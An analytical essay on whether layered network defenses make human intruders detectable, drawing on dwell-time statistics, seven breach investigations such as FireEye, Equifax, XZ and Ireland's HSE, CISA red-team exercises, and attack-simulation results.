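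The 22 seconds measure how soon the second group gets access, which may be well before it does anything. In a 2025 case described by Help Net Security, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. The group later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. The defender had more than an hour to deal with an apparently minor infection on one machine, though not the days that a typical dwell time would suggest.

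Shorter dwell times also don't necessarily mean that defenders stop the damage. In Sophos' cases, intruders who stole data typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected it. Intruders also tried to reach Active Directory 70% sooner than the year before, but defenders took 16% longer to detect them after that attempt, the stage when detection matters most.

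Sophos thinks speed can help defenders, because attackers rushing to outrun detection may make more noise than they intend. That would support the claim that pressure from defenders exposes intruders. But Sophos offers this as a possibility, and its dwell times can't show whether attackers became noisier or detection improved.

### Intrusions that investigators date wrongly or never find

Investigators need records to trace an intrusion back to the first access and calculate its dwell time. Sophos found that cases with logs missing because they weren't kept long enough had doubled in a year. The main reason was firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. If an intruder came in through such a firewall a month ago, the earliest surviving trace may be a week old, and an investigator without other evidence could record a dwell time of seven days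 instead of 30. Intruders who delete logs can cause the same error. More missing logs could therefore lower the published median.

The error in dwell-time figures is probably largest for the longest intrusions. Scott Runnells of Mandiant told SecurityWeek that gaps appear in the data as dwell time increases, because some of the more critical records no longer exist.

Dwell-time statistics leave out intrusions that nobody finds. Suppose 100 intruders break in and defenders eventually find 60 of them, with a median dwell time of 14 days. The median for all 100 is the time by which defenders have found 50, which is longer than the dwell time of about five-sixths of the intruders they found. If defenders find fewer than half, the true median is unknown, however short the published one is. The omitted intrusions are the strongest evidence against the claim that intruders are detectable.

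Finding long-hidden intruders makes dwell-time statistics look worse. In 2017, Mandiant's median dwell time for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, said investigators had uncovered more intrusions that had been active for several hundred days, which he called a positive development that "increases the dwell time statistic" (Bisson, 2018). The breakdown for that year fits his explanation. Victims in the region who found intruders themselves took a median of 24.5 days, compared with 42.5 days in the Americas, while the region's median for intrusions reported by outsiders was 305 days.

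### What the figures can say about hardened networks

Dwell times describe only the intruders who got in. Suppose a poorly protected company has ten intruders. It finds nine of them, all criminals, after three days and the tenth, a spy, after 120. If it hardens its network enough to keep out the criminals but not the spy, its median dwell time rises from three days to 120, even though the company is safer.

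We would also need to know how hardened each victim was to learn whether hardening makes intruders easier to detect, and dwell-time reports rarely record this. Sophos does report that multi-factor authentication was missing or badly set up in 59% of its cases, and that 29% involved unprotected machines. But it doesn't match these figures with dwell times or show how common the same weaknesses are among similar companies that weren't breached.

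The closest thing to a comparison is between the clients Sophos monitored and the victims who called it for help, since monitoring is one kind of hardening. The median dwell time was two days for monitored clients and five for those who called for help. In the previous year's data, according to SC Media's *MDR vs IR*, the medians were one day and seven. Monitoring probably explains part of the difference, since someone watching a network should notice intruders sooner.

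The groups aren't alike, however. Ransomware made up 65% of the call-outs in the earlier data and only 29% of the cases among monitored clients. Monitoring also picks up small intrusions that an unmonitored company might never notice or pay someone to investigate, which adds short dwell times to the monitored group. The median for monitored clients doubled from one day to two between the two years, while the median for call-outs fell. Yet Sophos (2026), which sells the monitoring service, says in its press release that defenders' faster reactions were particularly notable among monitored clients. The cases may have changed between the two years, and the one-day increase could be small before rounding.

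Even a fair version of this comparison would test only whether monitoring shortens dwell time, not whether an extra firewall or a better-divided network forces intruders into actions that reveal them. To test that, researchers would have to compare networks with similar monitoring and similar attackers but different barriers, and count the intruders the barriers stopped as well as those who got through.

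## What gave intruders away in investigated breaches

Investigations of individual breaches are better evidence of what exposed the intruders than dwell-time statistics, which don't show this. In the seven considered here, the first clues ranged from a second phone on an employee's account to a login that took half a second too long. In three, security software raised an alert while there was still time to limit the damage, but nobody acted on it.

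### Alerts with innocent explanations

In late November 2020, an alert at the security company FireEye showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone. FireEye used two-factor authentication, so logging in to its network required a code from a registered phone as well as a password. FireEye's CEO, Kevin Mandia, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). His staff checked anyway and found that the employee hadn't registered the phone. Mandia said this was at first a "severity-zero alert" (Dark Reading, *FireEye's Mandia*), which suggests that it initially had very low priority.

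The intruders were otherwise very careful. Mandia concluded that they worked for a foreign intelligence service. They used methods that counter security tools and forensic examination, and they went after particular people and information instead of searching widely. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that he told the Senate they had been in the network for several months but weren't active every day, and might spend three hours there and then stay away for a week.

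More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the company's copy of Orion, a SolarWinds software product, and found code hidden in its official updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the code the next day.

The FireEye breach is the clearest of the seven cases in which a barrier exposed an intruder. The intruders got past the defenses at the edge of the network through a trusted update. But to log in as an employee they needed a login code as well as a password, and they registered a phone to get one. If FireEye had required only a password, they would have had no reason to register a phone. The code requirement made them do something unusual, as the intruder's dilemma predicts, though it didn't keep them out. The clue came months after the break-in, and it would have been useless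 if FireEye's staff had assumed that the employee had bought a new phone.

In 2023, the US State Department discovered the theft of its e-mail through a rule it had created itself, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). (The Board brought together officials and outside experts to investigate major incidents for the US government.) On June 15, the department's security team noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems. The next day, the rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. It analyzed a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the event as moderate, investigated it and contacted Microsoft that same day.

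The intruders belonged to a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge the digital tokens that identify someone as a valid user. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let it open government and business accounts too. Stricter login requirements at the State Department would therefore probably not have forced the intruders to take extra steps. They gave themselves away by reading the mail, which was the purpose of the operation. A log of mail access can record this however intruders get into a mailbox.

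Microsoft believes the accounts were first accessed on May 15, a month before the State Department noticed. This date may partly reflect the standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion could have begun earlier. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

Nobody has found a trace of the key's theft, which may have been the hardest step. By the time the Board finished its review, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including one involving a theoretical quantum computer, but still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021. It had already compromised the device of an engineer from a newly acquired company when Microsoft gave the engineer access to the network. Microsoft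 believes this intrusion was probably connected to the later one but has produced no specific evidence. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and it had no automatic system to tell staff that an old key was still active.

The Board's review also contains some evidence that pressure makes intruders more visible. Storm-0558 had previously used better-hidden networks, and Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption forced it to use infrastructure that was easier to identify. This helped investigators only after the State Department had noticed the theft. When Microsoft disabled the key, the group almost immediately turned to phishing, in which attackers try to trick people into giving them access. Disabling the key therefore pushed the intruders toward a method that was easier to detect, but by then Microsoft was already watching for them.

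### A repaired sensor and a slow login

Equifax, one of the largest US credit-reporting companies, had a device to inspect network traffic for malicious activity. One of the device's digital certificates had expired, so it let encrypted traffic through uninspected throughout the theft. *Data Protection*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, says that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says that the device had been inactive for 19 months.

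On July 29, 2017, an Equifax network administrator doing routine checks found a certificate problem that had stopped traffic inspection, and replaced the certificate. When inspection resumed, the administrator saw signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running in unusual ways. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the affected website offline the next day. By then the intruders had been stealing data for about 76 days. The breach affected 148 million people.

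The Equifax intruders disguised their traffic, but they ran approximately 9,000 queries, or nearly 120 a day, which Equifax officials told GAO was many more than normal operations would need. They also found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them reach 48 databases beyond the three connected to the website. The system logs recorded their commands, but this activity didn't produce an alert. Equifax later used the logs to work out what the intruders had taken.

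Equifax officials also blamed a lack of segmentation, which had let the intruders move from one database to the next. More barriers might have limited the theft or produced failed connections for someone to notice. But adding a layer would probably have helped less than maintaining one the company already had, which detected the intruders on the day it started working again.

The clue to the backdoor in XZ, a free software package that many Linux systems use to compress files, came from slow logins rather than a security product. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), who wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher," reported that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a Linux system, were using a lot of processing power. A tool for finding programming errors was also reporting problems. In his comparison, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds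 with the suspect version of XZ and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the official XZ releases.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first infected release to late February and the second to March 9. Freund published his warning on March 29, about a month after the first of these. Someone had disguised most of the malicious code as test files, and anyone who checked only the project's public code repository would have seen nothing wrong. The backdoor also seemed to contain countermeasures against analysis.

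According to Freund, the first infected release caused errors and crashes on some machines, and the second contained changes meant to work around them. Whoever was responsible had therefore noticed some of the problems and was already trying to reduce them. Freund says he investigated because of the backdoor's slowest step, so he might not have looked if the backdoor had been faster.

Few ordinary users were at risk when he published his warning, because the infected software had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux systems. Testing new software on a small group before releasing it to everyone is a kind of layer, though its main purpose is to find ordinary bugs. In this case it gave someone time to notice the backdoor but didn't guarantee that anyone would.

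### Alerts that nobody acted on

In November and December 2013, thieves stole financial and personal information on as many as 110 million customers of Target, a large US retailer. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, analyzes the theft using the stages of the kill chain. Its main finding, according to Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014), was that Target's anti-intrusion software had sent the company automatic warnings at two of the stages, when the thieves were installing malware and when they were preparing a route for removing the data. Chiacu, covering the report for Reuters, writes that there was no indication that Target responded to the malware warnings.

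These warnings were correct and covered more than one stage of the intrusion, and at least some identified the thieves' exit route before they had finished using it. According to the intruder's dilemma, any one of these warnings should have been enough.

The attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), shows the same problem over a longer period. Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack* dates the break-in to March 18, 2021. According to BornCity's *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*, the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools on the first infected computer on March 31, both commonly used by ransomware groups. The ransomware ran on May 14, so the HSE had 44 days after the first alert to deal with the intrusion.

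The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from the consultancy PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), and the US health department, HHS, summarized its main findings. On May 7, the antivirus software found one of the same tools on six servers, and on several more in the following days. The review called the intruder's actions noisy and "unstealthy", but the HSE did not identify or contain the attack before the ransomware ran.

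The HSE also received warnings from outside its network. SC Media reports that the HSE's antivirus provider e-mailed the security team about many threats that nobody had dealt with. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, says that Beaumont Hospital identified malicious activity on May 12 and alerted the HSE. The attacker was browsing folders and opening files on the HSE's systems that day and the next.

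Two other organizations, a hospital and Ireland's Department of Health, did act on their detections and prevented the ransomware from running on their networks. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* reports that the department's security provider alerted it to suspicious activity, and that the department contacted the National Cyber Security Centre and blocked the ransomware from affecting most of its systems.

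This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any of the seven cases. The same criminals attacked several connected organizations over the same few days, and those that responded to warnings came out much better. The comparison isn't perfect, because the department and the hospital had smaller networks to defend and the intruder had probably spent less time in them. But the HSE had more warning than either of them needed.

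The US federal agency whose staff missed an alert in July 2024 is a third example. The same team contained the intrusion within about a day once it responded to later alerts, which suggests it had the skill and tools to act on the first one.

### Why alerts go unanswered

Some organizations have nobody whose job is to respond. The Stack reports that the HSE had no team able to detect, investigate and respond to alerts across its whole network. Its information security managers were short of resources and busy evaluating the security of the COVID-19 vaccination system. Nobody escalated the antivirus alerts, and the Irish Times adds that the HSE lacked the expertise to understand them. The HSE also had no documented plan for responding to an attack, according to HHS. A better detector would have made little difference to an organization in this position.

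In other organizations, staff see the alerts but don't believe them, because the base-rate problem leads them to expect false alarms. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) mentions a breach at another US retailer, Neiman Marcus, in which the intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms. Staff took the alarms for false positives and ignored them.

The intruders were setting off the alarms here, so there were plenty of real ones. Suppose staff had a one in 10,000 chance of taking each alarm seriously, independent of the others. Over 60,000 alarms, they would have had a 99.8% chance of taking at least one seriously. That they took none seriously suggests that the decisions weren't independent. Once people have decided that a certain kind of alarm is harmless, they dismiss the next thousand for the same reason. This is the blind-spot problem again, except that the blind spot is a belief among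 the staff. An intruder who sets off more alarms of a kind that defenders already ignore doesn't become much easier to detect.

Organizations could try to avoid the problem by letting software respond without waiting for a person. Target's FireEye anti-intrusion software could delete malware automatically, but the company's security team had turned this function off before the attack, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Target ignored its own warning system*. Two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, which could halt a company's e-mail and web traffic. False alarms therefore make people less likely to respond and make automatic responses too disruptive to use instead.

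FireEye and the State Department each responded to a type of alert that usually has an innocent explanation, while the HSE didn't respond to the more alarming discovery of a criminal hacking tool on six hospital-service servers. The strength of the evidence therefore doesn't explain the difference in their responses.

FireEye and the State Department probably both benefited from having skilled people available. FireEye's business is investigating intrusions, and CISA staff were already looking for threats at the State Department when the department discovered the theft. FireEye's alert was also quick to check, because the employee could say definitively whether the phone was theirs. That makes it much more useful than an alert that takes an analyst half a day to investigate and still leaves doubt, even if both are false equally often. The State Department had no similarly quick check and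 spent a holiday weekend analyzing the data with Microsoft's help.

### The seven cases compared

In the table, the delay runs from the intruders' first known access to the first clue, except where stated.

| Case | First clue | Planned control or luck? | Delay | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye, 2020 | Second phone registered for login codes | Planned | Several months | Staff checked with the employee, then began a full investigation |
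| US State Department, 2023 | Unusual access to mailboxes | Planned (custom rule on paid-for logs) | About a month, perhaps more | Contacted Microsoft within a day |
| Equifax, 2017 | Odd commands in network traffic | Planned, but out of order until a routine check | 76 days from the start of the theft | Blocked addresses, then took the website offline the next day |
| XZ, 2024 | Slow logins | Luck | About a month from the first infected release | Freund investigated and warned the public |
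| Target, 2013 | Malware warnings | Planned | Warnings came as the thieves installed malware | No known response |
| Ireland's HSE, 2021 | Antivirus alert on the first infected computer | Planned | 13 days | No effective response before the ransomware ran 44 days later |
| US federal agency, 2024 | EDR alert on a server | Planned | 4 days | None until further alerts 16 days later |

In six of the seven cases, the first clue came from something people had set up to detect intruders, so luck played a smaller part than the stories might suggest. Equifax was lucky, though, that the repair came when it did and not months later. The controls mostly worked, and the larger failures were in maintaining them and responding to them.

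The earliest clues didn't get the best responses. Software flagged the intruders after 13 days in Ireland and four days at the federal agency, but nobody acted. FireEye got its first clue only after months but followed it up. Hindsight explains part of this pattern. Investigators who know how an attack ended can search the records for the earliest alert that anyone could have acted on. At FireEye and the State Department, the "first clue" is the one that someone followed up, and there may have been earlier ones that nobody recognized. The attackers were also different. Those in Ireland were criminals who made little effort to hide, while those at FireEye and the State Department were probably spies.

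A clue supports the claim about layered defense only if a barrier forced the intruder to do whatever produced it. This is fairly clear only at FireEye, where the intruders registered a phone to get past two-factor authentication. It is plausible at the federal agency, where the intruders installed a relay tool to get around restricted access. In Ireland, one of the tools the antivirus software detected steals passwords, so the intruders may have been detected partly because they needed passwords for other machines, but almost every network has that barrier.

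In the other four cases, the intruders would probably have left the same clue on a network with fewer barriers. The State Department intruders had to read the e-mail they wanted, and the thieves at Target had to install their malware somewhere. These cases support monitoring, particularly of whatever an intruder is likely to want, but they don't show that adding barriers makes intruders easier to detect.

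Detection also came too late to prevent most of the harm. The State Department had already lost tens of thousands of e-mails, Equifax had lost the records of nearly half the US population, and the intruders at FireEye had reached the tools the company used to test its customers' security. Freund's discovery is the best example of a clue found before widespread damage. The Irish hospital and the Department of Health also stopped the ransomware in time, and CISA lists no theft or damage at the federal agency.

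### The victims who noticed nothing

All seven intrusions were discovered, so we can't use them to estimate what share of intrusions are. But two were part of larger campaigns, and investigators could count the victims in those campaigns who hadn't noticed anything.

The hidden code in SolarWinds' updates led to breaches at dozens of organizations. According to Mandia, these organizations didn't know about the breaches until law enforcement or a business partner told them. The Record reports that Senator Mark Warner believed the intrusion would still have been undetected if FireEye hadn't revealed it. His view is a guess that nobody can check, but it fits Mandia's account.

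The intruders who read the State Department's e-mail had also broken into the mailboxes of 21 other organizations and 503 individuals. The State Department was the first victim to notice, and it told Microsoft, whose key the intruders were using. Microsoft told the Commerce Department a week later. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. The log that had exposed the intruders cost extra, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide adequate logs to all customers at no additional charge.

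One organization out of 22 is about 5%, but this isn't a proper detection rate, because the State Department's discovery cut the intrusion short and some of the other victims might have noticed it within another month. Still, well-defended organizations can clearly miss a skilled intruder for weeks, and whether one victim detects an intrusion may depend more on that victim than on the intruder.

The two campaigns also show how intruders can become more detectable by attacking more targets. Suppose each victim independently has a 5% chance of noticing a method, and the first to notice warns everyone else. An intruder who attacks one organization then has a 5% chance of exposure, and one who attacks 22 has a 68% chance. Shared blind spots reduce that chance. If only seven of the 22 keep the log needed to notice the method, it falls to 30%. An intruder who saves a method for a single valuable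 target avoids most of this risk, and is also less likely to appear in a collection of cases like this one.

Like Mandiant's data, official investigations tend to leave out intruders whom defenders removed quickly. The two Irish organizations that stopped the ransomware appear in the record mainly because the HSE, which was attacked at the same time, failed to stop it. Published cases therefore omit intruders whom nobody found and many whom defenders caught almost at once, and readers cannot tell from the cases alone which group is larger.

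## Detection rates in red-team and decoy experiments

Breach investigations leave out intruders whom nobody found. In a test, the testers know everything they did, so they can compare it with what the defenders noticed and count the misses.

There are three main kinds of test. In a red-team exercise, skilled people spend weeks or months trying to reach valuable systems in a real network, usually without the security team's knowledge. Automated attack simulation runs large numbers of scripted attacks against an organization's defenses and records whether the defenses blocked them, logged them or raised an alert. Product evaluations, such as the NSS Labs tests that Frei analyzed, check whether security software recognizes a set of attacks. Only red-team exercises test all four links of the claim, including whether anyone acts on an alert, but each one covers a single organization.

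### Three networks that CISA broke into

CISA, which investigated the July 2024 break-in at a federal agency, also runs red-team exercises at federal agencies and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large organization with sites across the United States. The organization regularly tested its own defenses and hardened its network in response. The red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, so it resorted to phishing. Two of the first seven employees the team e-mailed gave it access to their computers.

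Internal barriers also changed what the team did. Firewall rules differed between and within sites, which was one reason the team kept varying its methods of lateral movement. At one site, only the domain controllers (the servers that manage a network's accounts) could communicate between the public and private sections, so the team had to go through them. The team collected scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, but was slowed down because it couldn't crack any of them. It reached workstations connected to two sensitive systems. A prompt for a second proof of identity kept it out of one, and it ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other.

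Hardening therefore forced the team to take extra steps, as the first link requires, yet CISA saw no sign that anyone noticed the team while it was trying to stay hidden. CISA lists ten kinds of activity that gave the defenders an opportunity to detect it, including the phishing, unusual use of accounts and odd outgoing traffic. If the defenders had an independent 20% chance of detecting each kind, the team would have had only an 11% chance of escaping notice. At 5% each, its chance would have been 60%. One exercise can't establish the true figure, but this one suggests that the chances of detection were low or that the misses had a common cause. CISA blames inadequate monitoring of the organization's computers and network.

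In early 2023, CISA began an exercise called SILENTSHIELD at a large federal agency without telling the agency's security team. The red team got in through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and took over that part of the network. It lacked the passwords for the Windows part, so it got in there by phishing. It then found a former employee's file of administrator passwords, took control of the whole Windows network and moved into another organization's network that trusted the agency's. The security team learned of this only when CISA told it, five months into the exercise.

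The agency had missed some very visible signs. A bug in one of the red team's tools produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's software didn't flag it. The EDR software caught several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff didn't always review its alerts. System administrators noticed something odd and spent weeks investigating, but they worked separately from the security team, which didn't know about the investigation.

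The agency was also used to catching its own red teams, which relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and got past nearly all of the agency's detections. Defenders eventually identified one of the team's files and wrote rules to detect others like it. With those rules they found several similar files but missed the team's six other remote-control tools. Frequent self-testing may therefore improve an organization's ability to detect its own testers more than its ability to detect other intruders.

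The third exercise, in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), lasted about three months at another critical infrastructure organization. The red team sent phishing e-mails to 13 people, and one of them ran the malicious files. The workstations had two EDR products, and the one the team didn't know about stopped the files and raised an alert. The team had to look for another way in and found a backdoor that someone had left on a web server after an earlier security test. The second EDR product worked as a layer should, but nobody read its alert.

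CISA considered the backdoor so dangerous that it told the organization about it, and detection then improved greatly. The defenders began searching for intruders and declared an incident. They noticed that a powerful login key was being used at unusual times and for unusual durations. Over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines, and the team had to spend a lot of time rebuilding its access. The team still reached some of the sensitive systems but found no way into the network containing the industrial equipment.

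The defenders made almost all of these detections in the Linux part of the network. They missed the takeover of the Windows part, about two weeks after the break-in, and never found the team on some old machines that had no EDR. The exercise is good evidence that competent defenders can find an intruder once they are warned to look, but in a real attack they would not have received that warning.

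### Thirteen deliberate provocations

At the end of two of the exercises, the red team tried to get caught by carrying out 13 conspicuous actions, such as scanning the internal network, creating administrator accounts and running fake ransomware. The actions were nearly the same in both exercises. The table sorts the reactions that the organizations reported to CISA.

| Reaction | Organization tested in 2022 | Organization in the 2024 report |
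|---|---|---|
| People noticed or responded | 2 | 4 |
| Only an automatic control responded | 1 | 4 |
| No reported response to the action | 10 | 5 |

Both organizations missed the creation of new accounts with full control of the Windows network, at least at first. The second organization had an alert for this, but someone had switched it off. After the testers pointed this out, the organization switched the alert back on, and it worked when the testers repeated the action. Both organizations also missed the use of a stolen administrator account to run programs on other machines, and an unencrypted connection from a domain controller to the internet, which CISA says should never happen. A skilled intruder rarely fails, so defenders would need to notice successful actions like these to catch one.

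Individual employees weren't especially good at noticing attacks either, but there were enough of them for someone to report one. When the fake ransomware appeared on nine people's screens at the second organization, only two reported it. Five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working. From those two reports, the security staff found every affected machine. If each person has an independent two-in-nine chance of reporting an attack, nine people have about a 90% chance of producing at least one report, so the compound formula fits this case well.

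The second organization may have done better mainly because its defenders had already spent weeks chasing the red team and knew that someone was inside, rather than because of its network. The organization tested in 2022 had no such warning. It did stop one large collection of account data and sent the computer involved for forensic examination. This discovery alone could have triggered a full response, but by then the red team had controlled much of the network for weeks and was trying to be noticed.

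### Tests of British financial firms

UK financial regulators run a similar program called CBEST. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, testers imitate real attackers on firms' live systems. The latest results, in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), come from 13 assessments of firms such as banks, insurers and asset managers. The testers most often imitated capable state groups, organized criminals and malicious insiders.

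The testers used attack tactics successfully 469 times, or about 36 times per assessment. We can't calculate a detection rate from this, because the Bank doesn't give the number of failed attempts or of successes that the firms noticed. It says that firms with poorly tuned monitoring were less able to detect the early stages of an attack. Some firms also failed to inspect network traffic properly, which let the testers hide their activity in legitimate-looking traffic or connect to the outside from unmonitored devices.

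The firms rated themselves more favorably in a separate self-assessment of how well they gather and use intelligence about attackers, scoring above their own targets in every area. They gave themselves the highest scores for day-to-day intelligence operations, which the Bank takes as a sign of well-established processes for detecting and analyzing threats. Both findings could be correct, because a firm can be good at gathering intelligence and poor at detecting intruders, but the contrast is a reason to prefer tests to questionnaires.

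### What hundreds of millions of simulations show

Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) summarizes the company's latest Blue Report, which covers more than 338 million automated, simulated attacks on customers' networks between January and June 2026. The customers' defenses blocked 69% of the attacks, logged 58% and raised an alert for 14%. Picus sells these simulations, so it benefits from finding gaps.

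The table adds earlier figures from Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* (2024) and Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. The last column assumes that every attack that raised an alert was also logged.

| Report | Blocked | Logged | Raised an alert | Alerts as a share of logged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 37% | 16% | 43% |
| 2024 | 69% | 54% | 12% | 22% |
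| 2025 | 62% | 54% | 14% | 26% |
| 2026 | 69% | 58% | 14% | 24% |

Organizations now record many more attacks than in 2023 but don't raise more alerts. In these figures, the main weakness is therefore the third link, from telemetry to alerts. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that performance problems caused 49% of detection rule failures, up from 24% a year earlier. The share caused by log collection problems fell from 50% to 41%. Collecting more logs may contribute to the performance problems, since it gives the rules more data to process.

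If an intruder had a 14% chance of triggering an alert at each of six independent steps, the chance of at least one alert would be 60%. If staff acted on half of the alerts, the chance of detection would fall to 35%. These estimates are rough because the steps of a real intrusion aren't independent and Picus' average covers very different attacks.

The 14% is also less alarming than it looks, because an organization may not need an alert about an attack it has already blocked. If the percentages describe the same attacks, 31% got through, and between 17% and 31% got through without raising an alert. The share is 17% if every alert was about an attack that got through, and 31% if every alert was about a blocked attack. Knowing the exact share would be more useful than either published average, because the attacks that get through without an alert matter most.

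This year Picus also tested what an attacker could do after getting in, using software that carries out whole attack paths inside the network. Defenses blocked only 37% of these actions. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) contrasts this with 69% at the edge of the network, but the 69% comes from a different kind of test and covers all kinds of defenses, including those on individual computers. Inside the network, defenses blocked certain methods of lateral movement and of gaining higher privileges 85–90% of the time, but blocked network mapping and data collection only about 10% of the time. An intruder could therefore learn a great deal before doing anything the defenses were likely to stop.

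We shouldn't rely too much on the exact numbers. Picus reports that defenses on individual computers blocked 83% of attacks, while SafeBreach, which also sells simulations, reports about 53% for its customers in 2025. The two companies have different customers and probably use different attacks, so a "prevention rate" partly reflects the choice of test. Picus' score for the education sector fell by 30 points in a year, while its score for transportation rose by 29. Picus takes such changes as evidence that good security doesn't last without constant testing, but a change in customers could also cause them.

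### Why good product scores don't predict detection

Product evaluations don't cover most of the reasons defenders missed intrusions in CISA's exercises. Some old machines had no detection software installed, the alert for new administrator accounts was turned off, and staff ignored alerts from EDR products that had correctly identified the red team's files.

Suppose a product recognizes 95% of attacks in an evaluation. An organization installs it on 80% of its machines, has 80% of the alerts working properly, and reads half of the alerts in time. If these rates are independent, the organization will act on about 30% of attacks. A product that recognized every attack would raise this to only 32%, while reading every alert in time would raise it to about 61%.

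A product's score also depends on which version of an attack the evaluators choose. Help Net Security reports that when Picus used a well-known password-stealing tool in the most familiar way, defenses blocked one known version of it 94% of the time. When Picus used the same tool to steal passwords in another way, they blocked it 3% of the time. An evaluation that included only the familiar method would give the product a high score, even though an intruder could use the other one.

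### Where a decoy would have helped

None of the three organizations that CISA tested seems to have used decoys, but decoys could have helped. CISA recommends creating fake service accounts to detect attempts to crack passwords. In 2022, the red team collected the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts. If the team requested them for every account it could find, a single fake account would have been enough to expose it.

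During SILENTSHIELD, the agency had rules for detecting this kind of password theft, but they looked for the names of particular tools, and the red team got past them. Decoys don't depend on identifying the tool, because the intruder's choice of target reveals the intrusion.

Decoys work much less well against a selective intruder. Suppose an organization has 610 real service accounts and one decoy, and an intruder requests the passwords of ten accounts at random. The chance of touching the decoy is 1.6%. The organization would need about 61 decoys to raise this to 62%. An intruder who already knows which account to use may not touch any decoys, however many there are.

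The decoys also have to look real and stay secret, and someone has to read the alerts they trigger. The SILENTSHIELD team could read some of the agency's detection settings from the machines it had broken into, and used them to avoid detection. If the agency had kept a list of decoys in the same place, the team could have avoided them all.

### Do better-hardened organizations detect more?

These tests provide little evidence that layered defenses make intruders detectable. The organization tested in 2022 had some of the strongest barriers in CISA's exercises, yet it noticed nothing while the red team was hiding and reacted to fewer provocations than the organization in the 2024 report. The comparison isn't fair, since only the 2024 organization had been warned, but it shows that a network can have strong barriers and poor detection.

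Attack simulations gave similar results. In Picus' reports, the share of attacks blocked fell from 69% to 62% and then recovered, while the share that raised an alert barely changed. SafeBreach found that organizations with integrated, centralized defenses did better than those with fragmented systems, which struggled regardless of their budget or number of security tools. SafeBreach mainly measured how well defenses stopped attacks, so its findings are only indirect evidence about detection.

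There is still a good argument that some barriers make detection easier even when they don't force an intruder to take extra steps. At the agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise, almost any computer could contact the most sensitive servers. CISA argues that allowing access only from certain computers and accounts would greatly reduce ordinary traffic to these servers, so abnormal activity would stand out. For example, if a server receives 1,000 innocent connections a day and one from an intruder, analysts who check ten at random have about a 1% chance of checking the intruder's. If restricting access cuts the innocent connections to ten and the intruder still gets in, the chance rises to 91%.

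Reducing innocent activity around a valuable system is one way to address the base-rate problem. This favors barriers that limit such activity over extra products that inspect the same busy traffic. However, CISA didn't test this by restricting access and repeating the attack.

Detection improved most clearly when the defenders changed how they worked. After CISA revealed itself to the agency's security team, the two met every week for about three months. CISA didn't tell the defenders which machines or files to look at. The defenders began reviewing EDR alerts every day, wrote rules to detect suspicious behavior instead of particular tools, and combined records from different parts of the network. They responded faster to known methods, uncovered some they had missed, and noticed new attempts at lateral movement. They already knew someone was there, so this doesn't show how well they would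 do against a surprise attack, but the red team had been just as visible in the agency's records before the meetings began.

### Do tests overstate or understate real detection?

Some features of these tests make defenders look worse than they would against most real intruders. CISA's teams imitate skilled, state-backed attackers, and ordinary criminals are often less careful. The teams also do no real damage, while a ransomware gang eventually has to reveal itself. CISA sees only the responses that an organization reports, and it probably publishes the exercises with the most useful lessons. But CISA says that its teams commonly gain access to Active Directory and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively, so the published exercises are unlikely to be complete outliers.

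Automated simulations can understate how often defenders would detect a real intruder. A scripted attack may be a single action on a single machine, while a real intruder leaves a series of related traces that analysts can connect. Staff who know that a machine is running simulations may also arrange to ignore its alerts.

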